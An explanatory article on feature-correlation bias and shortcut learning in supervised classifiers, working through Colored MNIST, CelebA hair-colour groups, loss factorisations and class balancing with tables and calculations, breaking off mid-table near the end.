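# Feature-correlation bias in supervised learning: when an attribute that does not define the class predicts the label

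## What feature-correlation bias is

Feature-correlation bias is a fault in training data in which an attribute that does not define a class accompanies that class in most of the examples. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with face photographs in which most men have black hair and most women have blond hair. A classifier trained to tell the sexes apart from these photographs may learn to rely on hair colour, because it gives the right answer most of the time, and then label a blond man as a woman.

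### Training and testing a classifier

In supervised classification, a developer trains a classifier on labeled examples, such as photographs marked "man" or "woman". The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input x and returns a probability for each class. Training adjusts the parameters to fit these probabilities to the labels.

The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy loss. For a single example, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, lowers the average loss over the training set by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes a small change in the parameters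 that would reduce the loss and makes that change. The loss does not depend on which property of the photograph raised the probability of the correct label.

A training set is drawn from a training distribution, which is the set of probabilities with which the collection process yields each kind of example. Developers commonly split their examples at random into a training set and a test set, so both have the same distribution and share any quirks of the collection process. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer correlated with shape. Three rules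 would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, classifying by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar pictures could have distinguished between these rules.

### Attributes, groups and accuracy

Do and colleagues write the input as x = (u, b). The class attribute u is the property that defines the class, here the facial features that distinguish men from women. The non-class attribute b is any other property, here hair colour. Either can be a set of properties. Feature-correlation bias is a strong dependence between u and b in the training data, written p(u|b) ≠ p(u). In this example, the probability of a class attribute given hair colour differs greatly from its overall probability. The bias can also be written p(b|u) ≠ p(b), since both inequalities hold exactly when p(u, b) ≠ p(u)p(b).

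Suppose the collection holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and consider a rule that reads hair colour and nothing else.

| Group | Photographs | Type | Accuracy of the hair-colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, black hair | 900 | bias-aligned | 100% |
| Men, blond hair | 100 | bias-conflicting | 0% |
| Women, blond hair | 900 | bias-aligned | 100% |
| Women, black hair | 100 | bias-conflicting | 0% |

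Here p(man) is 0.5, while p(man | black hair) is 0.9. The classes are equally frequent, so the data have no class imbalance, which is a separate fault.

Bias-aligned examples have the value of b that is usual for their class, and bias-conflicting examples have a different value. The terms follow Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), who in *Learning from Failure* sort examples by whether a rule that uses only b would classify them correctly. The division is less clear in real datasets. Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022) acknowledge in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* that it is not always strict, and *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) adds a class of "bias-neutral" examples, whose value of b does not indicate a particular class. For example, if b is hair color and the class is sex, a red-haired person would be bias-neutral if red hair were equally common in both sexes.

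A group is all the examples that share one combination of class and non-class attribute, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Computing it requires a bias label, an annotation of the value of b, for each test example. The hair-colour rule scores 90% on average and 0% on its worst group. Trained models show the same gap in milder form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are unusually common in the contradictory pairs. The three labels, with and without negation, make six groups. A language model trained in the standard way reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

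### Dependence in the data and reliance in the model

The dependence between u and b exists before training, and anyone with bias labels can measure it by counting. Reliance is how much a trained model's prediction changes when b changes and u does not. Measuring reliance requires an intervention, such as recolouring the hair in a photograph and running the classifier again.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran this kind of test on text and found that a cue's correlation with a label can differ from a model's reliance on that cue. They selected ten surface cues that statistical tests had tied to a label in MultiNLI. They then had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue without changing the relation between the two sentences in a pair, and measured how far the probability of the associated label fell. Two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, had learned the task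 from the same data, but BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of its label were ten times higher with the cue than without it. The individual effects are upper bounds because a rewrite often removed several cues at once, but this does not affect the comparison between the two models.

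When researchers cannot edit the input that precisely, they swap the pairings instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A, and instruction B with visual cue B. The test pairs instruction A with visual cue B and measures reliance on the cue by how often the robot attempts the task that went with cue B in training.

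### When the correlation does harm

A correlation lowers a model's accuracy in use when four conditions hold together:

1. The non-class attribute predicts the label in the training data.
2. A classifier can read the attribute from the input.
3. The trained model uses it.
4. The association is weaker, absent or reversed where the model is put to work.

Nam and colleagues build the first two into their definition of a biased dataset. The second is needed because an attribute can predict the label without being readable from the input. For example, if each photographer took pictures of only one sex, the photographer's name would predict the label perfectly. But if the name is stored in a separate file and leaves no trace in the pictures, it cannot mislead a classifier that receives only the pictures. Whether a model uses a readable attribute depends largely on how easily it learns that attribute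 compared with the class attribute.

Relying on a non-class attribute can reduce a model's error when the data at deployment resemble the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression models in which, up to a point, more dependence on the attribute goes with lower error on data from the training distribution. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give an experimental example, also in regression. Their model predicted how often one optimisation algorithm would beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms only compare candidate solutions as better or worse, so stretching the scale of the scores does not affect their behaviour, but it changes many of the measurements the model uses as input. With all measurements available, the model explained 85% of the variation in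 the results on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to the unaffected measurements explained 45% on both, so testing only on ordinary problems would favour the model that does worse on stretched ones.

Tanaka and colleagues also give a formal definition, which is narrower than the first condition above. They call a feature spurious if, in training, it adds information about the label beyond what the class attribute provides, but adds none at deployment. Hair colour would not qualify if the face alone determined the label, because it would add no information. Models still learn to rely on such redundant attributes, so the definition excludes some of the cases that most need explaining.

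The fourth condition concerns average accuracy. The hair-colour rule misclassifies the blond man in the original collection too, but he belongs to a small minority there, so the error has little effect on the average.

### Harmless correlations

Many strong correlations need no remedy. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, searched image captions for features that tend to occur together, and they give visible teeth and a smile as an example of a benign pair. Teeth show when people smile in practically any collection of faces, so a smile detector that relies on teeth will still work on other collections. An earlier version of the paper, *Common-Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (2024), gives waves and the ocean as another example. The search also found that kites and people were correlated, and a kite detector was more accurate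 on images with people (97.9%) than on images without them (94.7%). The correlation coefficient for that pair was only 0.102, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because the size of the coefficient does not separate the harmful pairs from the rest, Zhang and colleagues have a person decide which pairs are harmful.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why a better statistic would not distinguish words that should determine the label from words that only correlate with it, because that takes knowledge of what the words mean. In a set of reviews whose writers mostly like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Word counts don't show either effect. In Eisenstein's toy model, praise for pizza and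 complaints about sushi each occur with probability (1 + α)/4, and the two crossed combinations each occur with probability (1 − α)/4. A pizza review is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 0.9 when α is 0.8, and a review containing a word like "delicious" could easily have the same probability of being positive. Setting α to zero removes the link between dish and verdict, but "delicious" still predicts praise, as it should.

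Ravuru and Srivastava found the same thing in film reviews. The words that passed their statistical tests had average odds ratios of about 5, well above the 2.86 for "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI, but they were ordinary sentiment words, which correlate with the label because they express it.

Under the textbook causal criterion, statisticians call a correlation spurious when it arises from chance or from a common cause. This criterion is useful, but it does not pick out exactly the correlations that cause harm. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that tides and the brightness of the night sky vary together only because the moon drives both, yet one dependably predicts the other. Eisenstein would reply that such cases are exceptions, since non-causal correlations are more likely to break in a new setting. Few researchers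 apply the causal criterion. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 12 defined spuriousness causally, while 126 defined it by whether a correlation generalises to new data and 104 by whether it is relevant to the task. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself. That seems right about the choice of class attribute, which a developer makes when setting the task, but once that choice is made, the dependence between u and b is a fact about the data.

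### The name

The older name, "dataset bias", first meant something broader. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, so each collection had recognisable characteristics. They then trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others. They suggested several causes, including the selection of images, photographers' habits and inconsistent labels. Each of these can occur without a correlation with the class. For example, if a collection shows every object from the side, a classifier may fail on front views even though the viewpoint predicts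 no label. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still used the term in this broader sense.

By 2020 the meaning of "dataset bias" had narrowed. Nam and colleagues called a dataset biased when a second, learnable attribute correlates highly with the target, and Geirhos and colleagues used "dataset biases" to describe cows nearly always standing on grass. Ahn and colleagues cite Torralba and Efros for the term and define it by correlation, with camels and deserts as the example. Do and colleagues proposed "feature-correlation bias" in 2024 because it describes the fault more exactly. *FACTS* (2023) had already used the similar term "correlation bias".

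In 2025 and 2026 the common names are "spurious correlation" and "shortcut learning". Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use both for sound recordings. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply "shortcut" to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can treat length or a flattering tone as a sign of quality. Papers in this literature usually call the class attribute the "core" feature and the non-class attribute the "spurious" or "shortcut" feature. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, also list "group robustness" and "simplicity bias" as names for the problem, but these terms refer to related, distinct ideas. Group robustness is even accuracy across groups, and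 simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns first. Researchers still don't agree on a definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Some define it as any feature that predicts well only on data like the training set, and others as any feature that a small disturbance of the input can upset.

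## Coloured digits: the bias as a factor of the training distribution

Researchers can set the strength of a correlation in synthetic data, whereas a collection of face photographs has whatever correlation between hair colour and sex its collector found. They also know every probability in synthetic data exactly, so they can check arguments about the bias with arithmetic. The most common synthetic example is Colored MNIST, which adds a colour correlated with the digit to each image in MNIST. The original MNIST images are small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

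### Building the dataset

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, assigned each digit one of ten distinct background colours. An image receives its digit's colour with probability ρ, and one of the other nine colours otherwise. The colour always matches the digit at ρ = 1 and is random at ρ = 0.1, because a random choice among ten colours picks the digit's own a tenth of the time. Nam and colleagues built a similar dataset in which the digit itself is coloured, with slight random variation in the shade. Do and colleagues adapted that dataset's code but returned to distinct background colours. The most biased version of their dataset has ρ = 0.995.

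The class attribute u is the shape of the digit, and the non-class attribute b is the background colour. Bahng and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether intervening on an attribute changes the label, which should stay the same if the attribute is non-class. For example, a 7 on a green background is still a 7 when the background is red.

With 60,000 training images and ρ = 0.995, about 59,700 images are bias-aligned and 300 are bias-conflicting. Nam and colleagues spread each digit's conflicting images evenly over the other nine colours. There are 90 conflicting combinations of digit and colour, so each has three or four images. Colours in the test set are random, so 10% of its images are bias-aligned and 90% are bias-conflicting.

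The design is still in use. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) reports results on the version with coloured backgrounds, again with ρ = 0.1 for testing, and on Multi-Color MNIST, a harder variant with two background colours per image. An image in Multi-Color MNIST can be bias-aligned in one colour and bias-conflicting in the other, and a method that reduces a model's reliance on one colour may increase its reliance on the other.

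### Two ways to write the loss

Standard training minimises the average cross-entropy loss over the training distribution. Do and colleagues rewrite this average so that the bias appears as a separate factor. They use only the product rule of probability, by which the probability of two events together equals the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

1. The average loss L runs over pairs of an image x and a label y, drawn with probability p(x, y). The loss on each pair is −log q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.
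2. By the product rule, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y|x). One can therefore think of drawing an image first and its label second.
3. Each training image has a single label, so once the image is fixed there is nothing left to average over. L becomes an average over p(x) alone.
4. The image consists of its two attributes, x = (u, b), so p(x) = p(u, b).
5. The product rule splits p(u, b) in either order, as p(u)p(b|u) or as p(b)p(u|b).

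Writing ℓ(u, b) for the loss on an image with shape u and colour b, and Σ for the sum over all combinations, the result is

L = Σ p(u) p(b|u) ℓ(u, b)

L = Σ p(b) p(u|b) ℓ(u, b)

In the first line, the collector picks a digit and then a colour for it. Class imbalance appears in the factor p(u). If some digits are more frequent than others, their losses have more weight in the sum. Feature correlation appears in the factor p(b|u) when the colour frequencies for a given digit differ from those in the whole collection, so that p(b|u) ≠ p(b).

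In the second line, the collector picks a colour and then a digit to go with it, so the feature correlation appears in p(u|b). Unlike p(b|u), this factor also includes any class imbalance, because it equals p(u) × p(b|u)/p(b). Without any correlation, p(u|b) reduces to p(u), which is still uneven if the classes are. Do and colleagues nevertheless base their remedy on the second line, because weighting each example's loss by 1/p(u|b) cancels the factor.

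The derivation treats the image as only a shape and a colour. Handwriting also varies in slant and thickness, but b can represent a set of attributes, so this simplification mostly affects the notation. A more important assumption is that u can be treated as equivalent to y. Nobody can count how often a shape occurs, because no two handwritten 7s are identical and the dataset records only labels. Do and colleagues therefore assume that the class attribute is distinctive enough to treat as one of ten values, with p(u) ≈ p(y) and p(b|u) ≈ p(b|y). This is reasonable for clearly written and correctly labelled digits, but less so if a 4 can look like a 9 or some labels are wrong.

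*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) avoids the substitution by starting from two labels, one for the class and one for the bias. The part of the input that shows the class depends only on the class label, and the part that shows the non-class attribute depends only on the bias label. All of the correlation is therefore in the joint probability of the two labels, which are independent in the test data but not in the training data. This model allows handwriting to vary freely within a class, but it assumes that colour has no effect on how people write a digit, which is certainly true when a computer adds the colour afterwards.

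### The size of the correlation

If the ten digits are equally frequent, each has probability p(u) = 0.1 and the data have no class imbalance. By symmetry, each colour also has probability 0.1. The correlation changes only how often each digit appears in each colour.

| | Digit with its usual colour | Digit with any one other colour | Same pair if colours were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the digit given the colour | 0.995 | 0.005/9 ≈ 0.00056 | 0.1 |
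| Probability of the combination | 0.0995 | 0.000056 | 0.01 |
| Expected images among 60,000 | 5,970 | 3.3 | 600 |

Mutual information measures the strength of the dependence as the number of bits by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about u. With ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty before seeing the colour is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. After seeing the colour, it is −0.995 log₂ 0.995 − 0.005 log₂(0.005/9) ≈ 0.06 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 3.26 bits, so colour provides 98% of the information needed to identify the digit.

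The same proportion holds for the training loss. A classifier that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The best classifier that sees only the colour assigns each digit its probability given that colour and has a loss of about 0.042. Shape could bring the loss down to zero, but if a classifier already uses colour this way, also using shape can reduce its loss by only about 0.042.

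A classifier that always predicts the digit usually paired with an image's colour is right on 99.5% of images like those in the training set and on 10% of images with random colours. Digit frequencies and colour frequencies are the same in both sets. The drop in accuracy comes entirely from p(u|b), which falls from 0.995 to 0.1 for the usual digit.

### What trained networks do at the same correlation

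Do and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, on the data with ρ = 0.995. It scored 80.2% on the test set with random colours. The bias-aligned images make up a tenth of that set and can contribute at most 10 points, so the network must have classified at least 78% of the bias-conflicting images correctly. Its overall score was well below what the same network reached with more conflicting examples, but far above the 10% that a classifier using only colour would get. The network therefore relied on colour only in part, even though colour almost always predicted the right label in training.

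Bahng et al. and Nam et al. ran the same kind of test on their own versions of the coloured digits. The table gives the accuracy of models with standard training on test images with random colours.

| Bias-aligned share of training images | Do and colleagues | Bahng and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | – | 77.6% |
| 98% | – | – | 62.3% |
| 99% | 87.5% | 89.1% | 50.3% |
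| 99.5% | 80.2% | 72.1% | 35.3% |
| 99.7% | – | 33.4% | – |
| 99.9% | – | 10.4% | – |

Within each column, accuracy falls as the correlation rises. It falls most steeply in the results of Bahng and colleagues, from 72.1% to 10.4%, while p(u|b) for the usual digit rises only from 0.995 to 0.999. The number of conflicting images changes much more over the same range, from about 300 to about 60.

At 99.5% correlation, the three networks' accuracies range from 35.3% to 80.2%, although p(u), p(b) and p(u|b) are the same for all of them. The correlation alone therefore does not determine how much a network relies on colour. Nam and colleagues used a fully connected network with three layers of 100 units and coloured the digits themselves, whereas the other two groups used convolutional networks and coloured the backgrounds. The training schedules also differed, so the comparison does not isolate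 the effect of any one choice. In an extreme case, Bahng and colleagues also trained a network with filters one pixel wide, which could register colours but not shapes. It scored 10% at every correlation level they tested.

### Why the ideal classifier ignores colour

Do and colleagues infer from their factorisation that a highly correlated non-class attribute will cause a model to depend more on b and less on u. This agrees with every column of the table as a description of what usually happens, but it does not follow from the factorisation.

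The average loss is a sum of one hundred terms, one for each combination of digit and colour. Suppose that a classifier is flexible enough to give a separate prediction for each combination. Then it can minimise each term separately, and cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, p(y|u, b). If the shape determines the label, colour adds nothing once the shape is known:

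p(y|u, b) = p(y|u)

This probability is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, so a classifier that uses only the shape brings all one hundred terms to zero. The factors p(u) and p(b|u) multiply each term by a weight, such as 0.0995 or 0.000056, but don't change which prediction minimises it. A classifier that uses only colour has a loss of at least 0.042, so it is worse than the shape classifier on the training distribution as well as on the test set.

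The argument holds for any imperfect correlation. At ρ = 1 the 90 conflicting combinations never occur, so their terms vanish from the sum. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape then both give zero loss, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the general form of this argument in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They define a perception task as one in which the class attribute determines the label. In such a task, the best classifier for the training distribution remains the best when the link between the label and the non-class attribute weakens or reverses. Puli and colleagues point out that the non-class attribute offers no improvement over the class attribute even in training. Reliance on it in perception tasks therefore cannot be explained in the common way, as the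 result of an attribute that improves prediction in training and fails to do so later.

A different factorisation makes the cancellation visible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the ideal prediction instead of the distribution of the inputs. With u for the class attribute and b for the non-class attribute, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|u, b) = [p(u|y)/p(u)] × [p(b|y, u)/p(b|u)] × p(y)

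Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of the non-class attribute to the middle factor and the effect of class frequencies to p(y). If the shape determines the label, the label adds no information to the shape, so p(b|y, u) equals p(b|u) and the middle factor is 1, however strong the correlation. The first factor is then 1/p(y), which cancels the last. The correct digit therefore has probability 1, and neither class imbalance nor feature correlation affects the ideal prediction. Both are still present in the distribution of the training images, where Do and colleagues locate them.

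Yang and colleagues say that a spurious correlation exists when the middle factor is well above 1 in training and equal to 1 in testing. By that definition, Colored MNIST with ten digits has no spurious correlation, although researchers use it as a standard example of one. Yang and colleagues do not seem to apply their definition strictly. They list a celebrity photograph dataset, with hair colour as the label, among those that contain spurious correlations, although Puli and colleagues count the same task among those in which the class attribute determines the label. For the ten-digit dataset, the definition p(u|b) ≠ p(u) is more useful because it describes the data without assuming that the correlation improves the ideal prediction.

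Trained networks can depart from the ideal classifier because they learn from a finite set of images. A network can reach a training loss close to zero by learning to read digits, or by classifying 59,700 images by colour and memorising the other 300. The two networks differ only on new images with unusual colours, and the factorisation does not explain why gradient descent would arrive at one rather than the other. For linear classifiers, Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for the shortcut to the way cross-entropy loss rewards large margins. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network trained to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, using data where a simpler feature correlates with the answer. During training, the simpler feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it, and at the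 maximum strength of correlation it always comes to dominate. Both explanations depend on the training process as well as the correlation in the data.

### When following the colour is optimal

A second dataset, also called Colored MNIST, differs in exactly the respect on which the argument depends. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it as a task with two classes and noisy labels. The construction has four steps:

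1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the provisional label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y.
3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label, except with a certain probability of disagreement. This probability is 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in another and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Colour the image green for 0 and red for 1.

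Recolouring an image does not change its label here either, so colour is still a non-class attribute by the test of Bahng and colleagues. But the colour follows the final label, after the random flip, so it carries information about the flip that the shape cannot provide. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images, while colour agrees in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, or 85% when the two are pooled in equal parts.

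Consider a training image whose shape and colour point to different classes, such as a green 8. There are two ways in which it can have arisen:

- The label agrees with the shape, and the colour disagrees with the label. The probability is 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125.
- The label was flipped away from the shape, and the colour agrees with the label. The probability is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shape's class is correct, given the disagreement, is

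0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.2125) ≈ 0.35

When shape and colour disagree, the colour's class is correct with probability 0.65, so the best guess for a green 8 is class 0. When they agree, their common class is correct with probability 0.94. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to always predict the colour's class. Shape should affect the classifier's confidence but not its prediction. This rule is right on 85% of images from the pooled training distribution, compared with 75% for a rule that uses only shape. It would also be the most accurate rule for either training set alone, because when shape and colour disagree, the shape's class is correct with probability 0.43 in the set where colour is wrong 20% of the time, and 0.25 in the other.

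The calculation does not depend on what the two attributes look like, so *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats the dataset as an abstract problem with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Swapping the roles of the two bits does not change the abstract problem, but it can change how a network behaves, because a network processes digits and colours differently.

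The measured accuracies in *Invariant Risk Minimization* fit the calculation closely.

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Standard training, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible classifier that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Best possible classifier for the pooled training data | 85% | 10% |

The last row follows from the probabilities above, and the others come from the paper. Standard training on the coloured images gave a training accuracy above 85%. No rule could be expected to exceed 85% on fresh images of the same kind, so the network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels as well. On the test set it scored 17.1%, slightly more than the 10% it would have scored by following colour alone. A classifier that read every shape correctly, but chose the colour's class in a random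 89% of the cases where shape and colour disagreed, would get the same score.

The network came close to the best solution for its training data by relying on colour, so the reliance is not a failure of training. A larger sample from the same sources would only have strengthened the evidence for following colour. Any method that removes the reliance has to give up training accuracy. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes looking for a classifier that is optimal in both training sets at once, using the fact that colour is less reliable in one than in the other. The resulting classifier scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. With ten digits and clean labels, by contrast, a classifier can stop relying on colour without losing any training accuracy, because shape alone always gives the right answer.

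The paper makes a similar distinction in its closing dialogue between two fictional students. One says that standard training makes most sense when some available classifier has zero error, because the ideal classifier that ignores unstable attributes then also has zero error everywhere. The student adds that finding this ideal classifier through standard training could require data from a great many sources.

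Researchers continue to use the noisy version. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the 25% label noise but uses a single training distribution, in which colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and reverses the link between colour and label for testing. When shape and colour indicate different classes in training, shape matches the label only a quarter of the time. A low test score on either this dataset or the ten-digit one reveals reliance on colour, but only the ten-digit score shows that training failed to find a better solution for the training data.

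When colour and shape disagree, the better predictor is the one that matches the label more often across the dataset. In the noisy dataset, shape matches the label in 75% of images, so colour is the better predictor when it matches in 80%, 85% or 90% of images, and would be the worse one at 70%. In the dataset with ten digits and perfect labels, shape always matches the label, so it is the better predictor even when colour matches in 99.5% of images.

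That advantage is narrow when the correlation is this strong. Suppose people had mislabeled a small share of the digits, spreading the errors evenly over the other nine classes, and the colours followed the recorded labels. If more than 0.5% of the labels were wrong, or about 300 out of 60,000, images whose colour matches a wrong label would outnumber images whose colour conflicts with a correct one. Following colour would then be the better choice when colour and shape disagree.

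## Hair colour in celebrity photographs: class imbalance and feature correlation compared

In the ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, the classes are about equally frequent, so the correlation with colour is the only bias. Collected data often have imbalanced classes as well. CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, has both problems when the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair. Hair colour is then the class attribute u and sex, recorded as male or female, is the non-class attribute b, the reverse of their roles in the opening example.

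### The four groups

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the number of training images in each group.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |
| Share blond | 24.2% | 2.0% | 14.9% |

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the same four counts. The last column shows the class imbalance, with 5.7 non-blond photographs for every blond one. The correlation appears in the bottom row, where all three shares would be 14.9% if the attribute and the class were independent.

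The odds ratio measures the correlation separately from the class frequencies, and it equals 1 when there is no correlation. The odds of being blond are 22,880/71,629 ≈ 0.319 for women and 1,387/66,874 ≈ 0.0207 for men, so the odds ratio is about 15.4.

Men make up 48% of the non-blond photographs and 6% of the blond ones. Only the blond class is therefore clearly dominated by one sex, and blond men are the only plainly bias-conflicting group. *FACTS* also counts a single bias-conflicting group in CelebA, and gives the correlation as 98%, which is the share of men who are not blond. That figure partly reflects class imbalance, since it would be 85% even if sex and hair colour were independent. Class imbalance also affects the formal test in *FACTS*, which treats an attribute as spurious if most examples that have it share one label, with a threshold of typically 70% or higher. About 76% of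 the women in CelebA are not blond, so at a 70% threshold being a woman would count as a cue for "not blond", although women are more likely than average to be blond.

### What balancing the classes changes

The usual remedy for class imbalance is to give each class the same total weight in training. LaBonte and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so:

- Subsetting removes random examples from the larger classes, once, before training starts.
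- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples of the smaller classes more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on examples of the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

On average, all three change the proportions in the same way. In CelebA, each blond photograph then counts 138,503/24,267 ≈ 5.71 times as much as each non-blond one, so the photographs of blond women count as about 130,600 and those of blond men as about 7,900.

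| | Original data | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Blond, among all photographs | 14.9% | 50% |
| Blond, among women | 24.2% | 64.6% |
| Blond, among men | 2.0% | 10.6% |
| Odds ratio, women to men | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Men, among blond photographs | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Men, among other photographs | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The factor of 5.71 applies equally to blond women and blond men, so it changes neither the odds ratio nor the share of men within each class. In Do and colleagues' factorisation of the training distribution, class balancing makes p(u) uniform but does not change p(b|u). Removing the correlation requires weights that also depend on b.

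Balancing the classes increases the dependence between sex and hair colour as measured by mutual information, from 0.084 bits to 0.184 bits. Hair colour is more uncertain when the classes are equal, so knowing a person's sex can remove more uncertainty. In the original data, the best guess from sex alone is "not blond" for both women and men. In the balanced data, it is "blond" for women and "not blond" for men, which is right 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores sex. Balancing therefore makes sex more useful to a classifier that cannot yet recognise hair colour well.

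### Two patterns of error

Two crude rules show the kinds of error that go with each bias.

| Group | Always "not blond" | "Blond" for women, "not blond" for men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 100% | 0% |
| Non-blond men | 100% | 100% |
| Blond women | 0% | 100% |
| Blond men | 0% | 0% |
| Average, original data | 85.1% | 55.1% |
| Average, balanced classes | 50% | 71.3% |

The first rule is an extreme case of favouring the common class. It fails on the rare class regardless of the person's sex, and measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals the fault. The second rule misclassifies the people in each class whose hair colour does not match the pattern for their sex.

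Trained networks use the hair, so they show these patterns mainly where the hair is hard to see, for example in a dark photograph. Suppose a network combines the evidence from the hair with the class frequencies by Bayes' rule, and a given appearance of the hair is equally strong evidence of blond hair in women and men. If the network does not use sex, it will predict "blond" only when the hair is at least 5.7 times as likely to look that way on a blond person as on someone else. If it does use sex, the required factor is 3.1 for a woman and 48 for a man.

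Class balancing divides these factors by 5.7, to about 0.55 for a woman and 8.4 for a man. This helps blond men considerably, but the correlation is unchanged, and a man still needs 15.4 times as much evidence as a woman to be labelled blond. Balancing also creates a new error. Because the factor for women is below 1, the network will label a woman blond when her hair gives no evidence either way. Yang and colleagues found a related drawback across their experiments: models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct.

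With more than two classes or attribute values, error can also differ between bias-conflicting groups. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) compares classification with regression on data with three label values and three attribute values, and reports that a classifier's test error in each bias-conflicting group was close to either 0% or 100%. An average over all bias-conflicting examples would hide these differences.

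The loss on each class does not reliably show which bias a model has. In *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025) attribute unequal losses to class imbalance and to reliance on features that are informative about only some of the classes. They call the second cause "class-feature bias", which is narrower than feature-correlation bias and defined differently. Their formal condition also cannot hold for two classes, the case they study, because a feature that changes the probability of one class must change the probability of the other by the same amount. To reduce both biases, they penalise the difference between the two classes' losses. This penalty would miss a symmetrical correlation like the one in the coloured digits, where a network can rely heavily on colour and still have much the same loss on every class.

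### Four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues place both biases in a wider scheme of four basic shifts. They split the ideal prediction into a class-attribute factor, an attribute factor and a class factor, p(y). They assume that the class-attribute factor is the same in training and in use, so any change must come from the other two. If an input has several non-class attributes that are independent of one another, the attribute factor is a product with one term for each, and an attribute unrelated to the label contributes a term of 1.

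| Shift | Condition in the training data | Example with hair colour |
|---|---|---|
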